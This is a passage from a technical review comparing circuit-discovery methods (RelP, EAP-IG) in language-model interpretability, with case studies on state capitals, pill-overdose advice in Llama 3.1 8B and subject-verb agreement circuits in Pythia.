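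Removing the first group made the model answer with the state every time. This supports the idea of a separate step from state to capital, and nobody picked the neurons by hand. Removing the groups for individual cities and states had less consistent effects. Removing "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of Austin by almost half, but removing "Los Angeles California" hardly changed the probability of Sacramento.

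The label "state name bias" fits the group's effect on one prompt but not on another. In the Georgia question, removing the group corrected the model's mistake by making "Atlanta" the top answer, as the label suggests. In the California question, however, removing the group made the right answer less likely and the state's name slightly more likely.

Most groups had little effect. Of the 25 tested on the Dallas question, only three changed Austin's probability by more than 2.5 percentage points. Some groups may matter more than this suggests, because a sizeable change in the logits can barely move a probability that is near 100%. Others may have received relevance only because they raise all five logits together.

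### Harmful medical advice

Researchers had already analysed state capitals and addition in detail, so they knew roughly what a good circuit should contain. *ADAG* also includes a less familiar case, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends that a user take all five of their leftover pills. The user is in a hurry, can't remember which pill to take next, and complains that the model's earlier advice was "ridiculous".

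Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. On the original prompt, they then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them, generated 50 replies for each change, and had a language model judge whether the advice was harmful. Without steering, 28% of replies were harmful. The third column below gives the correlation between a group's relevance and the rate of harmful replies across the variants.

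| Group's label | Neurons | Correlation with harm | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

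The first two groups are a success because the correlations and the steering agree. They suggest that the word "pills" triggers caution and that "ridiculous" works against it. A person reading the prompt might not have guessed the effect of "ridiculous". Removing the first group also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, so it did some general damage.

The other labels predict the effects of steering poorly. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, although the label suggests it should make such advice more common. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled harmful advice. The correlation is also misleading for the third and fourth groups, where more relevance went with less harm across the variants, but removing either group stopped the harm.

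The paper suggests that the third group mainly helps the model follow instructions. Its text calls the group "medical pronouns" instead of "urgent medication reminders". The automatic labels are best treated as guesses to test by intervention.

### An agreement circuit during training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* gives relevance a more limited role, using RelP to select candidate neurons and interventions to test whether they matter. It studies subject–verb agreement at different stages of training in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Scoring every MLP neuron at one token position took about 40 seconds on a single GPU for 400 sentence pairs. Using SAEs would have required training new ones for each stage.

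The test sentences resemble "The key to the cabinet", and the patch input changes the number of the subject ("The keys to the cabinet"). The agreement gap $G$ is the log-probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the other verb form. Two measures show how far a set of parts controls it:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{orig}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{patch}}}.$$

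To test whether the parts are necessary, the researchers set them to their average activations. To test whether the parts are sufficient, they swap in activations from the patch input and measure how far the model moves towards the other verb. Unlike a faithfulness test, both tests leave the rest of the model running normally.

The models learned agreement very early. Pythia-1B got 99% of sentence pairs right by training step 2,000 of 143,000, and 95% at the end. But the parts responsible kept changing, as the table shows. It lists how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed for both measures to reach 50%, the most important attention head, and the lower of that head's two scores.

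| Training step | Neurons needed | Leading head | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The circuit shrank sharply up to step 18,000 and then levelled off. Most of the ten versions of Pythia-410M followed the same pattern, and the leading head also changed in six of the ten. In two versions, the number of neurons jumped back up late in training, when it had become unstable.

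These numbers are upper limits, since a better ranking might reach 50% with fewer neurons. If RelP ranked neurons less accurately early in training, the circuit would seem to shrink more than it did. A variant of RelP that also counts effects through later MLPs gave the same trend, but it could have the same errors. RelP agreed with IG at the final step, but this doesn't show whether it was as accurate at earlier steps.

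The researchers tested every head directly, so the change of heads doesn't depend on RelP. Testing them all takes little compute because Pythia-1B has only 128.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of Pythia-1B, the researchers built a much smaller circuit by hand. They started with 21 neurons, most from RelP and a few from another method, and removed the three that mattered least. The final circuit has 10 neurons at the subject, the leading head in layer 13, and 8 neurons at the last word before the verb.

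Ablating this circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing its activations with those from the patch input moved the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. Applying each intervention to all the MLP neurons in these layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

The head accounts for much of this result, scoring 67% and 68% on its own. In the combined test, the researchers overwrite the head's output, so the 10 earlier neurons can affect the verb only by other routes. The 78% and 83% are therefore weak evidence about those neurons. The earlier test, which changed only neurons at the subject, is better evidence that such neurons matter.

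All 10 earlier neurons are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and other words, which fits their proposed role well. The circuit therefore seems to treat singular as the default. Of the 8 later neurons, 3 favour the correct verb form and 5 work against it. Ablating those 5 raised the gap by about 25%.

The circuit also worked on sentences it was not built from. On 80 examples from Wikipedia, it had a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut sufficiency to 42%. The later neurons may work only directly after a noun.

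The researchers don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. They left out the first MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions generally, but this MLP may be the first component to compute whether the noun is plural. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

### Testing the connections

Steering a neuron changes everything it feeds, so the result doesn't confirm any particular edge. Suppressing the Texas group could change the answer even if the graph's edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" were wrong, because the effect could travel through other neurons or straight to the logits.

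One could check that edge by suppressing the Texas group while holding the "say Austin" neurons at their normal values. If Austin's logit fell as far as before, the edge would carry little of the effect.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses this kind of test to link neurons to heads. The researchers swap a neuron's activation, then repeat the swap while holding fixed what a head reads from that position. For example, if the neuron's sufficiency were 6% in the first test and 2% in the second, 4 percentage points would pass through the head. The researchers found that many of the neurons that at first acted through the old leading head later acted through the new one.

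This is direct evidence about connections between neurons and attention heads, but it doesn't test RelP's scores for edges between neurons. The steering tests on the Dallas circuit and in *ADAG* don't check those scores either.

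## Whether circuits repeat across inputs, tasks and methods

Each of these case studies relies on one circuit found with one main method. A circuit explains a task better if it also appears on other examples of the task, doesn't appear on unrelated tasks, and doesn't depend on the method. Li and Subramani tested all three conditions with RelP and EAP-IG in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B.

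Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the easy and hard ARC questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then did the same with MLP neurons.

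Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. If an example's circuit has 20 components and 15 are in the task's circuit, its share is 75%.

Necessity measures how much more accuracy a model loses from setting the task's circuit to zero than from setting an equally large random set of other units to zero. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 30% without the circuit, and from 100% to 80% without the random set. The necessity is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In general, necessity is this difference divided by the model's normal accuracy.

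The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when the circuit of one of the other five tasks is removed instead. If a task loses 60 points in the first case and an average of 55 in the second, the gap is 5 points.

| | Components: EAP-IG | Components: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
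| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, in points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With both methods, the same components kept appearing across examples, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons appeared in most of the task's examples.

Components are reused so often partly because there are few MLPs to choose from. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has 24 components, and on addition almost all of those EAP-IG chose were MLPs. The model has only 26 MLPs, so any two sets of 24 must share at least 22. This also helps explain the low specificity, because removing nearly all the MLPs would ruin performance on any task. EAP-IG even gave identical circuits for logic and IOI in Gemma 2.

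### Different examples, different neurons

Low reuse of neurons could mean that the scores are noisy or that different examples use different neurons. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't lower accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani investigated this with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, which behaved much like neurons. Setting the 256 features in the task's circuit to zero left accuracy at 100%, but setting each example's own top 10% of features to zero divided the probability of the right name by more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. That seems reasonable, since the names differ too.

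A circuit found on one variant of a task may not work on another. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI with two names and IOI with three. It used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested each circuit on the other variant in the pair. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

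Averaging scores over a dataset can hide such differences, because the resulting circuit can be faithful while combining two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with a task about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition.

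The rule that a unit must appear in half of the examples has a different weakness. If a model handled a task in three ways, each for a third of the examples, the rule would exclude units used in only one of these ways from the task's circuit. Low reuse therefore does not necessarily mean that the scoring method made an error.

### RelP and EAP-IG on the same task

Li and Subramani compared methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 10 units each, with 4 in common, contain 16 different units in total, so their index is 4/16 = 0.25.

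The method affected which components were in the circuit more than the task did. RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an average overlap index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. When the method was the same but the tasks differed, the average for components was 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP.

This wasn't true of neurons, where the overlap between methods was 0.16, slightly higher than the average overlap between tasks, which was at most 0.12 in any model. The overlap between methods is also far above chance, since these circuits contain at most a few percent of the model's neurons and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.01 or less.

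EAP-IG's and RelP's component circuits also contained different mixes of components. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, attention heads made up 5% of EAP-IG's circuit and 81% of RelP's. RelP's circuit is closer to the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, though Gemma may do the task differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shares were similar, at 65% for EAP-IG and 60% for RelP. EAP-IG's circuits included more early-layer components than RelP's.

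Such differences limit the overlap. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit has 24 MLPs, and RelP's has 11 MLPs and 7 heads. Even if EAP-IG's circuit included all 11 of RelP's MLPs, the index would be 11/31, or 0.35.

EAP-IG's and RelP's component scores for the same example had a mean rank correlation of 0.36, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models and from 0.39 to 0.61 in the Llama models. These numbers may understate the agreement, because the paper describes them as correlations between EAP-IG's scores and the absolute values of RelP's. If EAP-IG's scores kept their signs, two methods that both scored three components −5, 1 and 3 would have a correlation of −0.5 despite agreeing perfectly. The Jaccard indices would also be too low if the same mismatch affected which components entered the circuits.

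### Close agreement on a grammatical task

By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that, for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, RelP and IG shared 44 of their 50 highest-scoring neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.79. All 18 neurons in the researchers' small hand-built circuit ranked in the top 35 under both methods.

Both numbers are for neurons, so granularity can't explain the contrast with 0.16. The length of the lists probably explains part of it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* compares RelP scores for direct and total effects. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024, which is an index of 0.21. The overlap between two versions of RelP can thus be almost as low as the overlap between RelP and EAP-IG in Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, which contain hundreds to thousands of neurons.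 A few neurons may score clearly higher than the rest, while the order further down depends on small differences.

Using a patch input made little difference on this task. Paired and unpaired RelP gave the same order for the top 50 neurons and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

The task probably matters too. The agreement sentences all had the same structure, and the researchers averaged scores over 400 sentence pairs before ranking the neurons, which removes some noise. Li and Subramani ranked the units separately for each example and used more varied prompts. Even with their procedure, the overlap between neuron circuits was 0.32 to 0.43 on addition, well above the average for all tasks.

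The agreement study also used a different version of IG, which changed only the activations of the MLP neurons and kept all others at their values on the original prompt, whereas EAP-IG changes every activation in the model at once. RelP also took its coefficients on the original prompt, so RelP and this version of IG estimated effects in nearly the same setting.

### Frozen attention and the altered prompt

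Both studies used RelP with frozen attention, so freezing alone doesn't make RelP disagree with gradient-based methods. But freezing could cause disagreement on tasks that depend more on where heads attend. In Li and Subramani's study, the patch inputs for IOI swap the names, and those for the three multiple-choice tasks reorder the answers, so in all four tasks the model probably has to attend to a different position to get the right answer.

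Running RelP's backward pass on the altered prompt could make this worse. Li and Subramani traced the log-probability of the original answer, but heads that look up the answer presumably attend to a different option on the altered prompt. EAP-IG uses the altered prompt for only one of its five gradients. It can also credit a component for moving attention to the right option, which RelP can't do when attention is frozen.

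This would fit RelP's bias toward later layers, since a component that affects where a head attends must come before that head. However, EAP-IG's errors could produce the same pattern, because all five models have gated MLPs, where double counting by ordinary gradients can inflate the scores of early components most.

One could separate these causes by running RelP on the original prompts as well, and by running it with ordinary gradients through attention, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did.

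### More than one good circuit

Redundancy in the model could also lead two methods to different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a method to select a circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.04. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gets every IOI prompt right.

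Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only when other heads fail. They argue that the model normally uses both circuits, but their results leave this uncertain. Removing either circuit lowers accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remain. If the model normally ran two independent mechanisms, one would expect the second to keep working. The training also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy and small size aren't enough to identify a single circuit.

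Searches can also find different circuits without a penalty on overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, in five Pythia models. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, and even between repeated searches with equally common tokens. But edges found for only one frequency range generally helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

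One could test RelP and EAP-IG in the same way, by keeping only the components that both methods select. If these shared components did most of the task, the low overlap would matter much less. Overlap alone is weak evidence about function. In Rai and colleagues' comparison of task variants, the median edge overlap was 0.54 when each circuit worked on the other's variant and 0.45 when neither did.

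### Which method is right

The disagreement doesn't show which method is more accurate. EAP-IG scores much higher on necessity for components, 0.56 against 0.11, but this score depends as much on the random set as on the circuit. The random set is supposed to contain as many heads and as many MLPs as the circuit, all from outside it, which is often impossible. On addition in Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG's circuit contains all 28 MLPs, so the random set can't contain any. On the hard ARC questions, RelP's circuit contains about 17, which leaves only about 11 for the random set.

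RelP may leave out an early MLP that every task needs. The first MLP in Pythia-1B may be one. If the random set includes that MLP, ablating the set may do as much damage as ablating the circuit, and RelP would get a low necessity score even if its circuit mattered a lot. EAP-IG's high score may come partly from including such MLPs, which would fit its specificity gap of nearly zero. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros hardly changed the averages, and the random set can still include an MLP that every task needs.

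For neurons, where a matching random set is easy to find, the two methods had almost the same necessity (0.49 and 0.50) despite sharing few neurons, so accuracy losses give no reason to prefer either method.

Patching single components would be a better test. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and MLPs, so patching each of them on 100 prompt pairs takes 23,400 forward passes. The components that only one method selects would be the most informative. Large effects on the answer would mean the other method had missed something important, while small effects would mean the method that selected them had overestimated them.

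None of this tests how well RelP ranks edges. Li and Subramani selected components and gave each circuit the edges between them, so two circuits with the same components had the same edges. This can hide large errors in edge selection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
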